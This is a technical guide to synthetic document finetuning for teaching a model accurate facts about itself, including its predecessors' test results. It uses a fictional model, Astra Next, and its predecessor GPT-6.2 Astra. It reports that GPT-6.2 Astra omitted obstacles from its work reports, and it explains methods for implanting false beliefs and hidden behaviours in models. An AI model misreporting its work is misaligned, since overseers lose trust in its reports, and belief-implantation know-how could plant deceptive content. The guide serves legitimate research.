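For the lineage entry, a vague wording would be "Astra Next builds on years of research at OpenAI." This resembles real launch copy, and it would be true of almost any model the company makes. "Astra Next follows three earlier Astra models in the GPT-6 series" is more specific but misleading, because most readers would assume that the public had used all three. A good version is:

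> OpenAI made Astra Next by further training the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. The Astra model released before that was GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI also trained GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled its release after safety tests.

The developer's records are the best source for this kind of entry, and regulatory filings can supplement them. For example, the summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that OpenAI published under the EU's AI Act shows that the company used private third-party datasets of text, images, video and audio.

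The limitation needs more care because people can easily misread the number. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The 59 percent measures something else. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

$$h = \frac{W}{W + P + N}$$

where $W$ is the number of wrong answers, $P$ the number of partial answers and $N$ the number of questions the model did not attempt. Correct answers do not appear in the formula. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 59 percent, it would have given about 24 wrong answers, since 59 percent of the remaining 40 is 23.6.

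"Like all AI models, Astra Next can make mistakes" is vague, and it hides large differences between models. On the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent. "Astra Next makes up 59 percent of its answers" is misleading because it names the wrong model and uses the wrong total. "Astra Next comes from a family with outstanding factual knowledge" would mislead in the other direction, even though the accuracy ranking supports it. A better wording is:

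> In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the predecessor of Astra Next, on factual questions at maximum effort. When it did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 percent of the time instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Until someone runs this test on Astra Next, readers should assume that it also guesses too often when it does not know a fact.

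The result probably doesn't depend much on whether models have seen the questions before, since overall scores on the benchmark's public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models. The same rate is less certain to hold in ordinary conversation, where questions may be easier.

OpenAI disclosed the past failure in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

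A vague entry might read "Earlier models sometimes had communication issues." A model could not tell from this what to watch for. "GPT-6.2 Astra hid its failures from users, but OpenAI has fixed this" contains two unsupported claims. "Hid" implies an intention that the tests did not establish, and "fixed" overstates what OpenAI did. The company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. Such instructions do not change the weights, so they offer no protection where another company runs the model without them. OpenAI was also still investigating the cause, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. A good entry would include these details:

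> In two OpenAI tests reported in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored about the same on most other alignment tests. New instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions there, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Astra Next has the same base model and may have the same fault, but nobody has tested it for this yet.

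The developer could add that it wants Astra Next to report every obstacle, but this belongs in a separate sentence that attributes the aim to OpenAI. The developer would need to test different framings of the documents to find out whether the addition helps.

### Compared with scraped text

A fact sheet can be written before the model exists, and it can include facts that nobody outside the company can know, such as the training history of an unreleased model. Scraped text can add things the developer did not think to test. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, including complaints that it misjudges what users want. Reports like these rarely come with a measured rate, so even an honest developer might leave them out of a fact sheet organised around measurements. The developer could instead include them as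 reports and note that nobody has measured how common the problem is.

The fact sheet's greatest weakness is its lack of independence, because the developer chooses the entries and has a commercial interest in how they read. Outside results can help, and so can exchanges like the one in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the findings. But the developer still decides which results to include, so the sheet needs an outside audit. Documents generated from one sheet also look like many sources, although they all repeat the same one. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, a model learned which of the conflicting news outlets to trust. A model can't learn this from the fact sheet's documents because they never disagree.

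Scraped text contains more errors than documents generated from a fact sheet, but the errors are more varied. Mint and Asianet Newsable based their articles about GPT-6.1 Astra on the same Wall Street Journal report. Mint quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in certain areas, while Asianet Newsable wrote of "systemic issues with deceptive behavior". A model trained on many such articles might average out some of the differences. A mistake in a fact sheet is repeated in every document, so nothing offsets it.

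A fact sheet is better for distinguishing between models, as long as it always uses full names. Mint's article often calls the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra simply "Astra", and a few paragraphs later discusses test results for GPT-6 Astra. A person can follow this with some effort, but a language model trained on the page could attach the results to the wrong version.

Errors are also easier to correct in a fact sheet than on web pages. The developer can change one entry, generate new documents and keep a dated log of changes, as OpenAI does for its system card. The developer cannot correct other people's web pages, and old copies of its own pages remain in archives. With either source, a model that has already learned the error needs further training.

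### When to keep the original reports

Developers can use both synthetic documents and original reports, and some originals are worth keeping in the training data. The strongest case is for keeping independent criticism of the developer, because readers have most reason to doubt a summary written by the company being criticised. Keeping the original also lets the model learn who made a claim and on what evidence.

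Original documents are also better when credible sources disagree. OpenAI's and the UK institute's tests gave very different impressions of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits. A developer writing a single entry would be tempted to settle the question in its own favour, whereas the two reports would preserve the disagreement and the details of each test. Originals are also better for results that depend heavily on method, because a full system card contains qualifications that a short entry would leave out.

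The developer has less reason to keep news articles that retell a report it already has, or launch pages with outdated figures. Vivid accounts of misbehaviour need more thought because models may imitate them. Tice and colleagues used a broad filter, so their results don't show whether a sober test report is as risky as fiction.

A few original documents will probably not teach the model much on their own, because varied wording mattered so much in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. A developer who wants the model to remember an outside report should keep the report in the training data and also generate varied documents that describe its findings and name its source.

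## Writing the documents and training on them

The next step is to turn the fact sheet into thousands of varied documents and train the model on them. Researchers have published this procedure in detail, but they have used it to teach either invented facts or a character that a developer wants the model to have. The mechanical parts should work just as well for true facts about a model, since the training loss is the same. The quality checks need more changes, because researchers teaching invented facts have less reason to worry about documents that add other false claims.

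### From fact sheet to training text

The procedure has eight steps:

1. The developer writes the fact sheet. Slocum and colleagues write several paragraphs for each fact, including background and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, would a year still last as long? Without guidance, different documents might give different answers.
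2. A language model breaks the sheet into key facts, which are short statements that can each be the subject of a document. This keeps the most striking entry from crowding out the others.
3. For each key fact, the model lists document types, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Each type puts the fact in different vocabulary and next to different subjects.
4. For each type, it lists document ideas, which say in a sentence or two what a particular document would contain. A generator without them tends to write the same news article again and again.
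5. The model drafts a document from each idea, often after writing a short plan that the developer removes.
6. It then critiques and rewrites the draft to remove contradictions with the fact sheet and state the fact more plainly.
7. A judge model discards documents that are still faulty.
8. The developer trains the target model on the remaining documents by next-word prediction.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 75 document types for each key fact, 40 ideas for each type, and between 1 and 10 documents for each idea. If each number from 1 to 10 is equally likely, the average is 5.5 documents per idea, which makes 75 × 40 × 5.5 = 16,500 documents for one key fact. A developer with fifty facts to teach would want fewer per fact, and should probably start by cutting the number of documents per idea, since extra documents on the same idea add the least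 variety.

### The standard recipe

Slocum and colleagues published the most widely copied recipe in October 2025. For each fact, they generated 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web documents as replay data. They put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat assistant from Meta, on the mixture in batches of eight.

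The model reads the tag, but the training doesn't teach it to produce the tag. If $g$ is the tag and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the document, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid g, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

which has no term for predicting $g$ itself. The model learns that text about the new fact follows the tag, and users never type the tag. It can still use the fact in conversation, but it is less inclined to bring it up unprompted.

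Without the tag and the web text, the fact becomes too salient. In one of the paper's examples, a model that had learned a false claim about the drug Relyvrio brought up the drug when giving advice on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The bias toward the fact is also visible in the model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared this activity before and after this kind of training, on the first few tokens of random text. An AI agent with access to the comparison was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the model. Slocum and colleagues found that web text reduced the bias and that adding the tag reduced it further, with little loss of belief.

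The recipe also leaves the model's original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The correction to a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ is $sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is the rank. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has about 67 million weights, while a correction of rank 64 has about 1 million, or 1.6 percent as many. Slocum and colleagues used rank 64. Rank 1 did much worse after one pass over the documents but worked well after ten, so a very small correction can be enough to teach the model a fact if training lasts long enough.

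### What makes a document effective

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents matter. They started with poor documents that contradicted the fact sheet in places, referred to the fact vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise these with a different aim each time. Making the documents more consistent with the fact sheet substantially strengthened the model's belief in the fact, as did stating the fact more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

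Making the documents look more credible also had little effect. The researchers rewrote them to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or nobody, and found no difference. Berglund and colleagues' models did learn which news outlet was more reliable, but their training data included other text that the outlets' claims could be compared with. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

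The qualities these results support, consistency and plain statement, are ones that an honest document should have anyway. A generator might invent an expert or a laboratory to make a document seem realistic or authoritative, but a developer can probably leave out invented people and institutions without losing much.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, starting with simple paraphrases of the fact sheet. Greater variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but a large difference on questions that required the model to reason from it, such as estimating a quantity that depended on it. A developer who tests only direct recall could therefore conclude that paraphrases are enough. Documents also worked better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens.

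The number of documents needed depends on how plausible the fact is to the model. Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and by 10,000 it was strong for the more plausible claims on the easier tests. More documents helped with absurd claims. For the plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well as training once on 40,000 documents. The probability the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training predicted later belief fairly well, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests.

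A developer could use the same measurement to decide how many documents each entry needs. Most facts about a new model should be among the easier ones to teach, but correcting something the model already gets wrong, such as its maker's name, might take more documents.

One round of critique and revision improved belief, but a second left it unchanged or slightly worse. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended character. The team recommends that developers on a limited budget save their strongest model for critique and revision, and let it rewrite the whole document. The team didn't test this advice in a controlled comparison, but it is sensible because faults are easier to see in a finished draft than to anticipate.

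### How Apollo Research changed the recipe

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adapted this recipe in 2026 and ran into a different problem. Its models answered direct questions about the new facts correctly but often did not use the facts during tasks. To make the facts more salient, its researchers dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web text too.

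They also made the documents more like the tasks. Suppose a model has to rewrite some TypeScript code, and the relevant fact is that European regulators prefer defensive programming. A document about what the rules require when rewriting TypeScript services is more likely to affect what the model does than a general document about regulators. The researchers also tried putting the test prompts in front of the documents, which raised recall more than anything else they tried. But it made some models write like web pages instead of answering users, and the team largely abandoned it. A developer who trains on the test prompts also can no longer use them to measure how well the knowledge generalises.

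Apollo's usual corpus had about 9,600 documents and 20.5 million tokens. The team compared one, three, five and seven passes over the documents while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed, and three passes often gave the best recall and behaviour. Three passes leave room for only about 3,200 different documents, so in those experiments repeating documents helped more than adding different ones. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible facts needed fewer unique documents, but three passes may not be best for every fact sheet.

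The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times across the team's synthetic data, a repetition that no single document would reveal. The researchers responded by listing names and phrases to avoid and by putting randomly chosen names in the prompts. They also recommend generating only about five documents at first, reading them, and correcting the fact sheet and prompts before generating the rest.

Training on documents also damaged some of the models. Some answers started normally but didn't end, trailing off into random tokens or text resembling a web page. This happened in 2 to 10 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers and almost none of Kimi K2.5's. The documents lack the chat format, which probably causes the model to partly unlearn when to stop. Adding stop markers to the documents was not enough to prevent the problem. Scores also fell on two general benchmarks, one for following instructions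 and one for knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues wanted facts that stayed in the background, and Apollo wanted facts that influenced a particular test. Neither group's settings are obviously right for teaching a model about itself. If a model tends to omit obstacles, that fact should affect how it writes a report, but not how it answers a request for a recipe. A reasonable starting point is to keep the web text, write some documents about the tasks where each fact matters, and compare versions with and without the tag.

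### How many tokens it takes

The corpora contain very different numbers of documents but similar numbers of tokens. In a third example, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on documents describing a constitution with five rules.

| | Slocum and colleagues | Apollo Research | Khursheed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the documents taught | One fact | Chosen facts | Five rules |
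| Synthetic documents | 40,000 | about 9,600 | about 13,000 to 14,300 |
| Tokens per document | about 500 | about 2,100 | about 1,750 to 1,900 |
| Synthetic tokens | 20 million | 20.5 million | 25 million |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Documents per training step | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Steps for one pass over the synthetic documents | 5,000 | 1,200 | about 1,600 to 1,800 |

Longer documents give the model more context for each fact, but fewer of them fit in the same budget. Apollo's researchers think shorter documents might have given them more variety.

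A fact sheet about a model would cover many more facts than these experiments did. Belief in plausible facts appeared after roughly 1 to 5 million tokens in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and Khursheed and colleagues used 5 million per rule. If the fact sheet had fifty entries, it would need 250 million tokens at 5 million per entry, or a billion at the full 20 million.

A billion tokens would make up only 2 percent of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, the size Tice and colleagues used, and 250 million would make up 0.5 percent. Slocum and colleagues paid about \$80 to generate 20 million tokens with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or \$4 per million. At that price, 250 million tokens would cost about \$1,000 and a billion about \$4,000. GPT-4.1 Nano cost them a fifth as much. Checking the documents carefully with a stronger model could easily cost more than writing them.

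The estimate treats the entries as separate, although one document can cover several. For example, a document about a model's lineage might also mention its predecessor's faults. But nobody has shown that a model can learn fifty related facts together as easily as one fact alone, and similar entries about different versions might interfere with one another.

### Base model or finished assistant

Researchers can test the results immediately if they train the finished assistant on the documents. If they train on the documents before chat fine-tuning, they have to repeat chat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning every time they change the documents. Some open models, including GPT-OSS, have no public base version, so outside researchers can only train the finished assistant.

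A pretrained model, when one is available, seems to be a better starting point than a model that already has chat training. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks on midtraining without success and often saw severe losses of capability. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained model was part of what eventually helped. Starting from a chat-trained model had also made its tests hard to interpret, because a model that declines to use a tool may be showing good judgement or may have forgotten how to use tools.

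Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that finished assistants also began to treat unrelated fictional things as real after SDF. The researchers asked models questions such as whether an entity was real or fictional, and measured the probability of the answer "real". For Harry Potter, Qwen3-14B's probability rose from 1 percent to 55 percent after training on documents about a hidden behaviour.

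They propose a compromise called grafting. The developer trains the base model on the documents, records the change in its weights, and adds this change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{SDF}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{SDF}} + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after chat training, and $\Delta_{\text{SDF}}$ is the change learned from the documents. This resembles midtraining because the right-hand side adds the effects of the documents and of chat training to the base model. It is only an approximation, because in real midtraining the effect of chat training would depend on what the documents had changed.

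Grafting taught the target facts about as well and did less damage. The table gives the average probability of "real" that Nutter and colleagues measured in Qwen3-14B for things that don't exist.

| Where the developer trains | Known fiction, no tag | Newly made-up names, no tag | Known fiction, with tag | Newly made-up names, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant | 51.7% | 58.8% | 25.7% | 27.7% |
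| Base model, then grafting | 29.9% | 23.2% | 16.0% | 9.7% |

The tag helped with both methods, but it also made the models show the behaviour in the documents less, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale for the trained assistant and 9.6 for the grafted one. Grafting can weaken the behaviour too. With Llama-3.3-70B, the trained assistant scored 74.6 and the grafted model only 42.5, although both believed what the documents described. This could be an advantage for documents about a model's faults, because the model should know about the behaviour without adopting it. But the difference between the two models almost disappeared after further training on conversations, so a developer should not rely on it.

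It is uncertain how much of this damage true documents would cause. They might blur the line between fact and fiction less than Nutter and colleagues' documents, which described invented companies and people as real. But the paper attributes the damage mainly to interference with the earlier chat training, which true documents would cause too. The effect was also smaller on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, where grafting prevented 37 percent of the confusion.

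Placing the documents as early as possible isn't clearly best. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that what a model learns last may be more salient, but also cites Tice and colleagues' finding that documents placed near the end of pretraining were somewhat less effective. Both points come from work on values, and the best position for plain facts may differ.

Unlike midtraining, grafting could also teach the finished model its own test results, because the documents can be written after the assistant has been tested. A developer could test the assistant, write its results into the documents, train the base model on them, and add the resulting weight change to the assistant. The addition might alter the rates given in the documents, so the developer would have to measure them again. Nobody appears to have tried this. A developer who can repeat chat training should probably put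 lineage and predecessors' faults into midtraining and use grafting only for later test results.

### A published prompt and what to change in it

Khursheed and colleagues have published all their generation prompts, which they adapted from those of Li and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 first divides the constitution into domains and subdomains, then extracts assertions about the model from each part. It then lists document types and ideas, and finally writes each document using the whole constitution, the relevant assertions, the document type and the idea.

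A developer could use several rules from the final prompt unchanged. Every paragraph should discuss the model, and the text should contain no placeholders. The generator must also "not make up values, reasons/motivations, preferences, or behaviors" that the constitution does not contain. The prompt for extracting assertions similarly forbids inventing them.

But these rules only make the documents faithful to the constitution, which is fictional. One training document presents ChatGPT's preference for cheddar over Stilton as an official OpenAI rule. The prompt requires facts such as the release date to be true, but it gives the generator only the model's name and maker. The generator must supply any other facts from memory, which may be wrong and will often be out of date.

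For true self-description, the generator should therefore take all its claims about the model from the fact sheet. It also should not invent numbers, dates, tests, quotations or causes. Khursheed and colleagues tell the generator to leave out dates because false ones could make a document look fabricated. A developer whose fact sheet includes dates should instead require the generator to use them.

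Some document types also need to be excluded, such as the audits, user diaries and interviews that the published prompt suggests among many others. Even if an invented audit reports a true result, it misstates who found it and makes one developer's account look like independent confirmation. Summaries, timelines, glossaries, and question-and-answer pages can convey the same facts without inventing another source. A document that needs an example of the model failing at a task can use a real test record or call the example hypothetical.

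The next check is to compare each document with the fact sheet claim by claim. Suppose a generator writes this about the fictional Astra Next and its real predecessor:

> OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of 30 percent of its reports, because its training had rewarded tidy summaries. Astra Next no longer does this.

| Claim in the draft | What the fact sheet has | Correction |
|---|---|---|
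| 30 percent of reports | More omissions than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, with no rate | Remove the number and give the comparison |
| Training rewarded tidy summaries | Cause unknown | Say that OpenAI had not established the cause |
| Astra Next no longer does this | Untested; may have the same fault | Say so |

All three errors sound plausible, so a judge model that scored only writing quality would miss them. A simple program can catch many invented numbers by checking that every figure in a document also appears in the relevant entry. A judge model is better suited to checking causes and finding missing qualifications.

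Khursheed and colleagues also publish the instructions for their judge, two of which would have to change for a corpus about a real model. One tells the judge to ignore incidental factual claims, so it might pass the invented 30 percent. The other tells it to reject any document in which the model actually breaks the constitution, even if the writer calls this a failure. Since the constitution requires honesty, the judge could reject the passage above for its one accurate claim, that GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out. This rule makes sense for teaching an ideal character, but here it would remove the model's past failures and leave its successes.

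No judge will catch every invented claim. If 1,000 of 10,000 drafts contain one and the judge finds 90 percent of them, 100 false documents will remain among about 9,100. The consistent statements in the other documents should outweigh these errors if they all differ, but if the generator keeps inventing the same plausible cause, the model may learn it.

Finding repeated errors requires looking at many documents together. Google DeepMind has a model scan batches of text for recurring patterns, merge those that appear in more than one scan, and then count how often each occurs in a larger sample. The team found that its documents included many stories in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. They also included what the team calls "propaganda", generic praise with little evidence.

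A corpus can mislead a model even when every document is accurate. Google DeepMind's team wrote example conversations in which Gemini asked for clarification whenever a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even about "What is 1+1?", because the examples never showed it answering a clear question directly. Documents about a fault could have the same effect if every document describes a situation where the fault appears. Some should describe situations where tests did not find the fault, if the fact sheet includes such results.

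### Common problems

Some of the remedies below come from controlled comparisons and others from practical experience. The remedies for invented numbers and missing failures follow from the changes above, but nobody has tested them in training yet.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model brings up its own history in unrelated answers | Too many narrow documents and too little replay data | Mix in equal amounts of web text; add a masked tag; use fewer documents |
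| It recalls a fact when asked but ignores it during tasks | Low salience, or documents unlike the tasks | Write about the tasks where the fact matters; compare training without the tag |
| It repeats a fact but cannot reason from it | The documents are close paraphrases | Add document types and ideas before adding documents |
| The same names or phrases recur throughout the corpus | The generator's habits | List phrases to avoid; leave out invented people; scan many documents together |
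| Documents break off in mid-sentence | A length limit or a forced output format | Check the endings; raise the limit or change the format |
| Answers end in gibberish | The model has partly unlearned when to stop | Train the base model and repeat chat training, or graft; measure the rate at several points |
| General benchmark scores fall, or tool use fails | Training has damaged the assistant's earlier skills | Start from the base model; include ordinary chat and tool-use data in later training |
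| The model treats fictional things as real | SDF on a finished assistant | Graft from the base model; add a masked tag |
| It shows a behaviour everywhere, not just where the documents place it | Every document describes a situation where the behaviour occurs | Add accurate documents about situations where it does not |
| It states numbers or causes that are not in the fact sheet | The generator invented them | Check every claim and figure against its entry; generate new documents and retrain |
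| It knows its successes but not its failures | The judge discarded reports of failures | Change the judge's instructions and compare the entries covered before and after filtering |

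## Testing whether the model believes what it was taught

After training, a model may repeat a fact about itself but fail to use it when it is relevant. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. They test whether the model uses the fact when reasoning about questions that involve it only indirectly, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way as facts learned in pretraining.

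A developer can adapt these tests to true facts about a model. The results are harder to apply to such facts, because Slocum and colleagues mostly tested falsehoods about the outside world, and Kutasov and colleagues tested descriptions of a model's intended character.

### Which facts are easy to believe

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two quicker methods, prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each fact, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that stores a fact and changes its weights so that the same subject leads to a different answer. AlphaEdit works on short statements, such as one giving the right temperature for baking a cake, so they split each fact's background story into single-sentence edits.

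They tried all three methods on 24 facts, which they sorted into four classes by how plausible a model would find them. The last column below is an inference and not part of their study.

| Class | Facts | Example | What it contradicts | Similar true fact about a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Nothing the model has read | Its predecessor's name or test results |
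| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of a recent event | Its maker's name, if it has learned the wrong one |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge | A limit that conflicts with what it has read about AI |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge | An ability that its training text calls impossible for AI |

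Most true facts about a new model should be easy to teach, like events after its training cutoff, because little in the pretraining text can contradict them.

These results should be read cautiously, partly because even the untrained model often sided with the implanted version of events after the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising news, so a version in which the events never happened sounded more likely. Similarly, a new model might guess its predecessor's name from the version numbers without being taught it. The scores also leave out refusals, and the untrained model declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, compared with 20 percent after training. Finally, facts about a model can conflict with the stock statements about itself that it learned in chat fine-tuning, whereas news events do not.

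### Use in indirect reasoning

To find out whether a model uses a fact, Slocum and colleagues set problems in which the fact matters but the question does not mention it. One implanted false claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), describe safety rules for a commercial bakery (a causal implication), and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget (a Fermi estimate, or rough calculation from assumptions). Baking temperature matters to the budget because it affects how long an oven lasts. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and ambiguous answers did not count.

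Both prompting and SDF did well on all three kinds of problem, although egregious facts had less effect on the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Some implanted facts affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models gave the implanted answer to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as often as to those in English, though all the documents were in English.

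Testing recall is a poor substitute for these tests. Google DeepMind asked Gemini abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the intended traits. Midtraining raised this score much more than chat fine-tuning alone did, but the early midtrained models still did not reliably show the traits in conversation. Apollo Research describes a similar gap between recall and use in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026).

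Suppose the fictional model Astra Next has learned from its documents that it miscounts 30 percent of lists with more than 100 items. A downstream task could give it 140 guests' names, a total bill and a tool for running code, and ask for the cost per person. If the model uses what it learned, it should count the names with code, or at least check its count, without a reminder. To test a causal implication, a charity that plans to process survey forms with Astra Next could ask it which steps need a second check.

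A Fermi estimate could ask how many of 200 stock reports will need correcting if half of them require the model to count a list that long. The answer should be close to

$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 30$$

A model that has learned only that it "sometimes miscounts" cannot work out this number. The developer should also include a list of five names. If Astra Next runs code to count them, it has wrongly learned that it cannot count.

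Careful models check their counts anyway, so the result to look at is the change from the untrained version.

### Keeping the fact under challenge

Prompting and SDF gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted beliefs. In one test, they told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, models had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

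Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment, but in the implanted story it passed by 52 to 48 percent. When warned that its training had included something false, the SDF model repeated the invented result, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated the amendment. The same pattern held for most facts outside the egregious class. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not really change what a model believes. SDF was less successful with egregious facts. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

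More reasoning made little difference to whether models kept their implanted beliefs. Qwen3-32B kept its beliefs with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and models switched positions partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. This may only mean that nobody has trained models to question their own beliefs.

Evidence changed the model's beliefs much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. But for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the false version misled the untrained model about as much. Models seem to accept search results even when they contradict what the models have learned.

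*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a shorter challenge that is easy to copy. The tester asks what the model knows about a claim, asks whether it is sure, and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model counts as believing the claim only if it asserts the claim in its first answer and again after each follow-up.

A model taught true facts about itself should still revise them when given good evidence. Astra Next should keep stating its 30 percent error rate when a user merely says that modern models count perfectly, but should accept a newer test result from its developer. It should also notice when a search returns a page about a different version. The developer should tell the model in some conversations that it is better than it thinks, and in others that it is worse. If the model changes its answer only when told it is better, it is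 probably biased toward flattering descriptions of itself. If it changes its answer in both cases, it is probably just agreeing with the user, which the developer can confirm by disputing its answers to a few questions about ordinary facts.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to rule out role-play. When they told a model to pretend a fact was true, it did well on direct questions but much less well when they asked it to examine its reasoning. They then set problems where acting on a false belief would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the belief much more often than the SDF model. A similar test for Astra Next could have a carer ask it to count a patient's tablets from a long list. If the model believes it has the fault it was taught about, it has a strong reason to check its count, whereas it might give a number straight away if it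 is only reciting the fault.

### Looking inside the model

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. If $a$ is the list of activations at the end of a statement, the estimate is

$$p = \sigma(w^\top a)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights learned from statements known to be true or false, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

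Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 statements that put real people, companies and plants in the right or wrong category. They applied it to the implanted facts and the original facts these replaced. After both prompting and SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted version as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious claims. But the model had abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged, so this result alone is also weak evidence of belief.

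In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which it had no extra training. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed merely by detecting the style of synthetic documents.

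The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. These misses are the best evidence that SDF can make a plausible claim look like ordinary knowledge inside a model. True facts about a new model resemble these claims about events more than they resemble the other implanted falsehoods.

A model may still believe an implanted fact even if a probe can separate that fact from genuine knowledge. One of these probes relied partly on features related to normality. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than web text did, and the probe may have detected this difference. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model also tended to mention the implanted fact. Documents about a model's faults should therefore avoid calling them surprising.

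*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* adds a different internal measurement, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it points towards. The paper counts how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the lens output while the model answers. Few such words appeared when an SDF model answered about the fact it had learned, but more did for false facts it had not trained on.

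Neither study applied its internal tests to facts about the model itself. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* changed what models were told about their own situation, but measured only behaviour and did not claim that the models believed it. A model may act on such a claim just to go along with what it was told. A developer could start testing for belief by running a probe on statements such as "Astra Next often miscounts long lists" and "I often miscount long lists" before and after training. The stricter test would need an experimental copy that had also learned some false facts about itself.

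### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

Learning a fact should change related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. Probing experiments measured both effects in two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three falsehoods. Each falsehood had 20 statements that it would make more likely, 20 that denied those statements, and 20 on unrelated subjects. For example, if astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have changed their science lessons by 2025. The probe's weights were the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

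The table gives the change in the average probability that a statement was true.

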